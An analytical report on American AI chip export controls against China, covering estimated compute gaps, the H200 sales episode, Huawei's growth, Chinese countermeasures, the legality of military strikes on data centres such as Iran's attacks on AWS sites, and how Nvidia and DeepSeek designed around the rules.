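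A rough check supports the 13 months. CSIS quotes estimates by Epoch that better methods improve AI threefold a year and that growing computing resources add a factor of 4.6, which together make 13.8. At that rate, a country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs ln 16 / ln 13.8 ≈ 1.06 years, or just under 13 months, to reach the leader's present level. (Amodei's fourfold annual gain from methods alone would make it two years.)

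The controls may not explain all of that delay, because Chinese companies also have less money. Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, according to Heffernan. If each side's compute had been proportional to its spending without the controls, China would still have been about 7.5-fold behind. The controls would then account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 in the 16-fold gap, which by the same formula is a delay of three and a half months. If the controls caused the entire gap, they delayed China by 13 months. Distillation may have made up about half of the delay in either case, leaving roughly two to six months.

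The low end is probably too low. Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been able to buy what they wanted, and the money they do spend buys less. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is over $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, for an older product than the B300. (Beijing had a hand in this price too, since by then it was limiting H200 imports itself.)

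At least one delay has also been reported. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia.

Direct comparisons of models also suggest a lag of months. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would pick the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Heffernan gives the lead as 2.7 per cent, but a percentage means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

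However, votes on everyday questions are a poor measure of how models perform on hard tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026, did well on public leaderboards, yet a joint American and British assessment found it significantly below the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Among military uses, the case for needing frontier training is currently strongest for cyber operations, so the controls may matter more to the PLA than the small overall gap suggests. But one assessment can't establish that a chip shortage caused the difference.

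The military evidence is otherwise thin. Costello estimates that PLA buyers took about a year to adapt to the rules. This is the closest thing to a measured delay, but it covers only purchasing. No public source identifies a Chinese weapon that arrived late or worked worse for lack of AI chips. If chips are short, Beijing can also supply the army before civilian firms such as games companies, so a cut in national compute need not reduce military AI by a similar amount.

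The controls may also target something that Chinese leaders care about less. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI chiefly as a powerful tool and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, the congressional commission that found the large compute gap, warns that Chinese manufacturers collect industrial data their rivals lack as they put open models to work, and that open models reduce the compute this takes. It concludes that successful controls on training might not prevent this kind of advantage. If that is right, the national-base version of the argument needs more than chip controls.

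### The H200 episode

Critics of the controls argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. They reason that a company that builds its AI on Nvidia's chips and software has less reason to buy from Huawei, which leaves Huawei with less money and fewer users to learn from, while the United States keeps a supply it could cut off later. Jensen Huang, as head of Nvidia, repeatedly made this argument to President Trump and his cabinet, according to Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres*.

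AI Frontiers objects that depending on American chips does not make buyers depend on other American technology. Buyers of Huawei's 5G equipment had to use Huawei's software, but Nvidia's chips can run anyone's models. Chinese developers trained nearly all their 2024 models on American hardware, and those models compete with American ones.

Beijing had shown its reluctance before the H200 came up. In August 2025, after Washington let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 again, the Chinese government cited security concerns and told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. About 700,000 H20s sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In October, customs officers began strict checks at major ports. By early November, regulators had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips, and those less than 30 per cent complete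 had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the order could cover much of the market, though Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied nationwide.

That same month, the White House also refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025).

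In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the reasoning inside the administration as a version of the dependence theory, in which H200 sales could slow China's push for its own chips while the ban on Blackwell preserved America's lead. Financial Express lists the conditions in the formal policy of January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what a supplier shipped to American customers for domestic use, and they could not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which incurred a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country.

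Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Chinese officials had already called in the large technology companies to ask how many chips they needed and for what, and were considering a rule that tied imports to purchases of Chinese accelerators. The Information reported in July 2026, according to CNA, that officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and that Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

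By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were then in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. If that figure is correct, Beijing was turning away compute equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's entire output for 2026. This estimate counts each H200 as one H100, because the two have the same arithmetic speed, although the H200 has more and faster memory.

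On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and had left them out of its forecast. Those sales are hard to reconcile with a Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 H200s. At a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the stockpile would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, more than six times those sales. Either Nvidia had not counted most of the chips as sold in that quarter, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

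Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain it. But Huang had resigned the week before over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities link to Chinese intelligence, and on the day of the announcement Nvidia also said its board had formed a panel to oversee compliance with export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quotes an analyst who thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. The halt matters less for the dependence theory than what Beijing did in the months before it, when the chips were available.

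The theory is right about Chinese companies but wrong about the Chinese state. The companies wanted the H200, and in October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no such approval, at a combined list price above $35 billion. The state, however, was willing to leave them short of compute to keep them from relying on an American supplier. The H200 episode doesn't show whether steady sales from 2022 onwards would have made the state less wary, because by 2026 Beijing had seen Washington stop, restart and reprice the supply several times, which would have made any buyer wary.

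### Did the controls help Huawei?

Nvidia argues that the controls shut it out of the Chinese market, speed up the growth of its Chinese rivals and leave less money for American research. It has lost a great deal of business in China, where by its own account its market share fell from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero. The argument about research is hard to accept for now, because Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Lost sales in China would hurt more if demand elsewhere fell.

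China's AI chip suppliers have grown quickly. They took 41 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, with a target of 2027.

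Allen and other supporters of the controls reply that China was already determined to replace American chips. In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. But Ren said this after more than two years of controls, so it doesn't show what China intended before them. China's long-standing ambition is also a weak defence of the controls if they made it much easier to achieve.

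In 2026, Huawei's growth is limited by shortages of memory and good manufacturing capacity, and Chinese demand far exceeds what it can make. A ban on Nvidia's chips would help Huawei expand if it were short of customers, but it could probably sell every chip it produced even if Nvidia were selling freely in China. The ban on finished chips has therefore done little to raise Huawei's current output, while the bans on memory and machinery have held it down.

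Nvidia's argument gets stronger with time. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows, and by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more. AI companies that have to use those chips help Huawei improve them, because they find faults in its software and can tell its engineers what future models will need. Nvidia built much of its own advantage this way. Epoch says this process is just beginning in China and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can, but the controls give them a reason to persist with Huawei.

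These points apply to selling China chips, not to selling it lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory, which would directly help Huawei make more chips. The January 2026 policy roughly followed this distinction. It relaxed the control on the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but kept the controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. Because Beijing kept most of the H200s out, nobody knows whether that combination would have slowed Huawei's rise.

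### Rare earths and other countermeasures

China has also used its own position in supply chains against the United States. In 2023 it banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure, and Micron later decided to leave the Chinese market for server chips. That August, Beijing began licensing exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. Chinese regulators have since accused Nvidia of breaking the country's anti-monopoly law.

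Rare earths give Beijing more leverage than any of these. Manufacturers need these metals for the strong magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. *USCC's Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes many of China's supply-chain measures as countermeasures to American restrictions and says the rare-earth rules standardise exports rather than ban them.

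The timing of the October 2025 rules fits the first claim. Beijing announced them ten days after BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and both governments suspended their measures in the truce that followed. The second claim is less convincing because a government that requires case-by-case permission can use the requirement as a ban whenever it chooses. China says the same about American licences.

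So China obtained at least a pause in one American control through its rare-earth rules. The H200 approval also followed trade negotiations between the two governments, according to CNA. Estimates of the compute gap leave out this drawback of the controls, which is that a rival able to retaliate can bargain for looser ones. China won the H200 concession but then let in only a small part of what it was allowed to buy.

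## Do chip factories and data centres become military targets?

A country can keep chips from a rival by restricting exports or by attacking chip factories and data centres, which are vulnerable because they are few, large and easy to find on satellite pictures. Strategists had discussed attacks on both for years before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026.

### Taiwan's factories

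According to estimates from the early 2020s, Taiwanese companies made about 60 per cent of the world's chips, and TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the most advanced generation. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share of these has probably fallen a little, but the company still introduces its newest processes in Taiwan.

According to the "silicon shield" theory, this concentration protects Taiwan. China bought more than $100 billion worth of Taiwanese chips in 2021 and would lose that supply in a war. Other countries would lose theirs too, which gives the United States in particular a reason to defend Taiwan. One American government analysis estimated that a Chinese blockade would cost the world economy up to $2.5 trillion.

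The shield works only if Beijing weighs its losses in this way, and Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, doubts that it does. The export controls have also weakened the shield, because they cut Chinese designers of high-end AI chips off from TSMC in 2022, so those designers no longer have that access to lose.

Some people argue the opposite, that the factories invite an attack. This argument is weak if it assumes that China would attack to capture and use them. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that TSMC could not keep producing without foreign equipment and parts.

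But China could gain from the factories' destruction even if it never used them. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, while Huawei, whose output is far smaller, can rely on mainland factories. If a war stopped the Taiwanese plants, the United States would lose far more new AI chips than China would. A Chinese leader who accepted the decisive-AI version of the argument might find that tempting. There is no public evidence that any Chinese leader reasons this way, though, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC.

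### The "broken nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants itself. They thought China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that the PLA aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris wanted a punishment that would hurt China without requiring the United States to fight.

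A threat by Taiwan to destroy its own chip factories if invaded is hard to believe, because it would have to wreck its most valuable industry when it was already losing a war. McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed. They also suggested that the United States plan to evacuate the engineers who run the plants, and that Taiwan could aim missiles at chip factories on the mainland. They cited as a precedent Sweden's threat to destroy its own iron mines if Nazi Germany invaded. Their proposal also included reassurances to China, such as a US statement that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

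They expected the Taiwanese to have "grave concerns", and Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, rejected the general idea. In 2023, after an American congressman mentioned blowing up TSMC, Chiu said that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* makes a more detailed case against the proposal. Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their own missiles, so destroying the plants would weaken its defence during a war. It could also harm Taiwan's economy more than China's, and a chip embargo would put pressure on China without the same damage.

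The embargo is the better idea of the two, but the United States has already imposed much of it. In 2020, factories in China made only 6 per cent of the chips the country used, so the threat in 2021 to cut off chips from Taiwan was very serious. China now makes more of its own chips and already can't buy the best AI chips freely. An embargo would still deprive it of a great many processors for phones and other products.

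Tom's Hardware reports that Elbridge Colby, whom President Trump nominated to run policy at the Pentagon, has said that destroying TSMC would be imperative if China tried to seize it, and that this should not be left to Taiwan. In a war, its plants could therefore be at risk from both sides.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) brought data centres into deterrence theory. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chair of the NSCAI; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive. They named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

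The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons that could overcome even its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded. They could steal its secrets, corrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so each has a reason to hold back.

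Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the harm rather than in retaliation for it. The main trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. To keep the arrangement stable, states would agree on a ladder of responses, starting with mild sabotage. They would also talk continually about what they will not accept and let each other verify what their data centres are doing. They would build the centres far from cities and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing for a race.

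Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' AI work for the deterrence plan to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this problem is bigger than the plan's inventors acknowledge. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the researchers inside have found a much better training method, so a government might miss a breakthrough or bomb a harmless project. David Abecassis adds that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years.

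Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses the same thing, so it may as well try. Suppose that a project costs C, that winning is worth V, and that sabotage stops it with probability q. Racing pays whenever

(1 − q) × V > C.

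If winning is worth a hundred times the cost of racing, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to make racing a bad bet. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and may steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the rival persists, other states will know its intentions and can consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't say what those steps are, but open war is an obvious candidate once sabotage has failed.

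Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get decisively ahead in AI, since the United States and China are only months apart. If they are right, there is much less reason to bomb chip factories or data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They also argue that many of the dangers critics describe come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, but a doctrine under which governments prepare to attack data centres could still make those attacks more likely.

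Other researchers at RAND would rather reduce what a state stands to lose. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the United States has less need to strike first. This could mean protecting the data centres that MAIM would leave exposed.

### The strikes in the Gulf

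The first attacks on commercial data centres were part of Iran's retaliation against Gulf states that host American forces, and had little to do with superintelligence. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it.

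AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. The drones took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fires and the water used to fight them added to the damage. Customers lost access to banking, payment and food-delivery services. In April, Bahrain lost a second zone and the whole region went offline.

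On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site over Amazon's support for the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. State television said the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in enemy military and intelligence work. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iran very likely hit the Emirati sites on purpose, since its other strikes had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. It is less clear whether the drone in Bahrain missed the data centre or was aimed at something nearby.

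Nobody has publicly shown that any army was using these Gulf data centres. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of what was known by 11 March, notes that Amazon shares a large Pentagon cloud contract. American forces also reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude, which presumably relied on Amazon data centres somewhere, during the campaign. But Pentagon rules generally require cloud companies to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on military premises. Military use of the Gulf sites is possible, because an army might want computing close to the fighting to cut delays. Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian.

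In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the $30 billion first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. By September, the Emirates were considering splitting the planned 5-gigawatt campus into a network of sites across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, from NDTV Profit, adds that officials were also considering missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls for military and other sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

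These plans are a problem for MAIM. Its supporters count on data centres being too big and too hot to bury easily, and want states to leave them vulnerable. The Gulf strikes have given every country near a conflict an ordinary reason to disperse and protect its data centres, and a rival may not be able to distinguish this from preparation for an AI race.

### When may an army attack a data centre?

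Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets a two-part test for a military objective. First, the object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Second, destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything that fails either part is civilian, and nobody may attack it. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

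Suppose an army rents servers in a data centre that also holds the records of several hospitals. Whether the data centre becomes a military target depends on what the army does there. The table applies Just Security's reasoning to four cases.

| The army's connection with the building | Effective contribution? | Definite advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| It runs targeting software there | Yes | Yes |
| It keeps one of several copies of its intelligence files there | Yes | Yes, but a small one |
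| It trained a model there last year and now runs it elsewhere | No longer | No |
| It has a contract with the owner but uses other buildings | No | No |

In the first two cases, under the dominant legal view, the whole building is a military objective, including the hospital servers. The attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. When nobody can hit one part of the building without the rest, the United States and Israel exclude the civilian servers from this comparison, while the International Committee of the Red Cross includes them. On either view, the attacker must count patients who would foreseeably die because their hospital lost its records, but not inconvenience to bank customers.

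If an army only stores a spare copy of its files in a data centre, an attack would bring little military advantage, and the danger to patients whose care depends on the building could easily make the attack unlawful. If the data centre runs the software that directs the army's missiles, the attacker has a much stronger case. The attacker would still have to consider less destructive means, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers alone.

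Iran's televised explanation fails the test outright. An attacker must establish what a building is used for before striking it, and when in doubt must generally treat it as civilian. The strikes were unlawful if the armed forces were not using the Amazon sites and had no firm plans to. If they were using them, there is too little public evidence to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

The test is also much narrower than the argument for export controls. On the national-base version of that argument, any chip in a rival country adds to its military strength. A commander who applied this reasoning to targets could bomb every data centre and chip factory the enemy had, and Article 52(2) exists to prevent exactly that. A factory that makes missile parts can qualify, but one that makes phone processors ordinarily doesn't. (The United States also counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort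 economically, a broader reading that most countries reject.)

MAIM has another legal problem, because its attacks would take place in peacetime, when the UN Charter's ban on the use of force applies. Hendrycks and Khoja say pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, but they concede few people see it that way yet.

### Choosing sites and protecting staff

The losses in Bahrain spanned several availability zones, so a customer that had copied its data from one zone to another could still lose everything. A company that wants its data to survive a war needs a copy in another country, though some governments require banks and public bodies to keep their data inside the country. Splitting an AI campus across distant sites makes training slow or requires very expensive links. Inference is much easier to spread out.

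The owner may also have to bear the loss. Leeds Beckett University (2026) concludes that Bahrain does not have to compensate Amazon under its investment treaty with the United States. The treaty requires compensation for war damage only when the host country's own forces requisition property or destroy it without military need.

Cloud companies can reduce the danger to civilian customers by putting military work in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres. The law requires governments to take such precautions where feasible, but a shared cloud is often cheaper and gives an army access to better chips. Separation also doesn't protect civilian customers if the enemy picks targets by who owns them.

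On 11 March, Iran published a list of targets that included Google's office in Dubai, Nvidia's research centre in Haifa and IBM's in Be'er Sheva, according to NDTV. A Pentagon contract held by the parent company does not make an office a lawful target, but that legal rule does little to protect the engineers who work there.

Employees remain civilians even when their workplace becomes a military objective. An attacker may not target them unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and routine server maintenance normally doesn't count as that. The attacker must also count their likely deaths as civilian harm. Employees can still die in a lawful strike, and they may not know they are at risk, because cloud companies seldom reveal which customers use which building. An employer that accepts military work at a site could at least tell the staff, keep as few people there as possible and let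 them leave when a war looks likely.

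## How has the competition changed what engineers design?

Compute depends on arithmetic, memory and the links between chips, and each American rule has limited only one or two of them. Nvidia's engineers cut whatever the current rule limited and kept the rest as strong as they could. Chinese developers then rewrote their software to suit the chips they could get. Since 2025, members of Congress have also asked for chips with a way to verify which country they are in, and at least one member wants chips that won't run without a licence.

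### How American rules score a chip

The central limit applies to a chip's total processing performance:

P = R × b

where R is the number of operations per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of each operation. Multiplying long numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying short ones, so the factor b puts chips that work at different lengths on one scale. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. R is the speed for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip performs every multiplication, and not the doubled "sparse" speed that manufacturers often advertise.

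An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, performs about 148 trillion and scores 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370. The threshold in the October 2023 rule is 4,800. The 2022 rule had in effect the same threshold, since 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits also come to 4,800.

The 2023 rule added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one forbidden chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and mount them side by side. The rule also set two lower thresholds at which a company had to notify BIS before selling to China. The first was a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, and the second was a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 has an area of 814 square millimetres and thus a density of about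 2.9. Its score is about 30 points below the first threshold and its density is about 10% below the second, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

In January 2026, BIS moved some chips to case-by-case review, and this time it seems to have set the limits around chips that already existed. The ceilings were a score of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores 15,800 and reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X comes closer, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

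The score can exaggerate differences between generations. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a performance gap of 23.6 times before the rules loosened and 3.54 times after. Dividing a score of 56,000 for Nvidia's B300 by the scores of the H20 and the H200 gives the same ratios. But the B300 reaches 56,000 only with 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly for inference. At 16 bits, it is a little over twice as fast as the H200.

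### Nvidia's chips for China

The table compares Nvidia's three main China models with the chips they came from.

| Chip | Sales to China | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Free until autumn 2022 | 4,990 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 4,990 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | Needed a licence from the start | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 2023, until October | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
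| H20 | From 2024, under licence since April 2025 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 |

The 2022 rule covered only chips with fast links, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the AI arithmetic unchanged. In the H800 it also cut 64-bit arithmetic from about 34 trillion operations per second to about 1 trillion, although the limits on individual AI chips did not require this. The H800 was therefore a much bigger downgrade for a nuclear laboratory, whose simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, than for a company like DeepSeek.

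BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023, which put the A800 and H800 over the limit. For the H20, Nvidia instead cut arithmetic speed by 85 per cent from the H100's, restored the links to full speed and fitted more and faster memory than the H100 has. Two H20s can read all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in about 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for two H100s, so they generate text for a single user slightly faster. A developer would need about 107,000 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of 16,000 H100s, so the chip is poor for training. It also wastes factory capacity, because it takes as much silicon as an H100.

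In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. The requirement also covered the MI308, a chip AMD had built for China, and AMD wrote off $800 million as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Nvidia took a different approach with its next design for China, the B30A. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, described it as more powerful than the H100 but "engineered to push the limits" of the export rules. The quoted phrase fits the H20 better. News reports gave the B30A about half the computing power of a B300, which would be a score of about 28,000, nearly six times the limit. On the published numbers, Nvidia could not have shipped it without the administration's permission, which the White House refused in November 2025.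 The White House may soon lose the power to approve such sales for a time. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before Congress, aims to block sales of chips in the B30A's class to China for at least 18 months.

By then Nvidia no longer wanted to sell weakened chips. Jensen Huang told reporters in December 2025 that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China" because buyers there would not accept them, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Huang had a commercial reason to say this, but Beijing had told companies that August to stop buying the H20.

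### Is building to the limit compliance or avoidance?

Nobody has shown that the A800, H800 or H20 broke the export rules in force when Nvidia designed them. Critics instead accuse the company of something like tax avoidance, which is lawful but defeats the purpose of the tax.

Gina Raimondo took this view in December 2023 as Secretary of Commerce. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, she would control it "the very next day". She argued that the cut-offs were a means of keeping China from training advanced AI, and that Nvidia's engineers knew this.

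Designing a chip to fall just under the limit can be defended as compliance, because a government publishes a number so that companies know what they may sell. A manufacturer that makes a van just under the weight at which drivers need a special licence has obeyed the law, and if vans that heavy are still dangerous, the legislature should change the weight. Officials also had the expertise to see what a limit on chip-to-chip links would and would not prevent. If they meant to ban every chip useful for AI, they could have written that rule and accepted the cost to American companies.

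The H800 plainly defeated the purpose of the 2022 rule, because it kept all the arithmetic performance that made the H100 good for training, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on it. The H20 is closer to real compliance, because BIS's concern in 2023 was mainly the training of frontier models, and the H20 is bad at that. Its strength in inference came to matter more from late 2024, when developers started releasing models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. BIS then extended the control to memory and links, which the rule had not covered when Nvidia designed the chip.

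### Training with slow links

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives an unusually full account of how to train on a weakened chip, the H800. The company used 2,048 of them for about two months. It estimated that renting the computing would cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip per hour, excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token, plus a shared expert that every token uses. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of arithmetic. But the experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back, and the H800 has limited bandwidth between chips.

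The engineers made several changes to cope with this.

- They limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the slow network between servers once for each server, then spreads to the right chips over the links inside it, which are about three times as fast.
- They scheduled the work so that each chip calculates on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. They set aside 20 of the chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.
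- They did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much space as 16-bit ones in memory and on the links.
- They avoided splitting a single layer's multiplications across several chips during training, a common method that needs very fast links.

The results were good. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours for this, so each H800 sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100 with full-speed links might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits. (The comparison flatters DeepSeek somewhat, because both chips can run twice as fast at 8 bits.)

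DeepSeek's engineers recovered most of what Nvidia had taken out, but doing so took programmers' time and tied up 20 units on each chip, or 15 per cent of it, in handling traffic. Not all of that loss is due to the export rules, because the network between servers is slow for American companies too. Nor did the controls bring about the invention of these methods. Google had trained models with a mixture of experts years earlier, and because DeepSeek published its work, a company with unrestricted chips can use the same methods and get more out of them.

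### Moving to Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's later attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips went badly. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the chips were unstable over long runs and had slower links between chips and weaker software than Nvidia's. Instability is a serious problem in training because the chips work in step, so one failure can stop thousands of others. It matters much less for inference, where an operator can send the request to another server. DeepSeek reportedly kept the Ascend chips for inference.

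Huawei's own engineers had shown a few months earlier that large-scale training on Ascend chips was possible. They reported training a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of the chips, using 30 per cent of their theoretical speed. But they had designed the hardware and could rewrite its software at every level, which an outside company can't easily do.

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips with optical cables, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix performs about 1.7 times as many operations per second as the Nvidia system but needs almost four times the electricity. The design makes sense for a country with plenty of power and too few advanced chips, although each system uses a lot of those chips.

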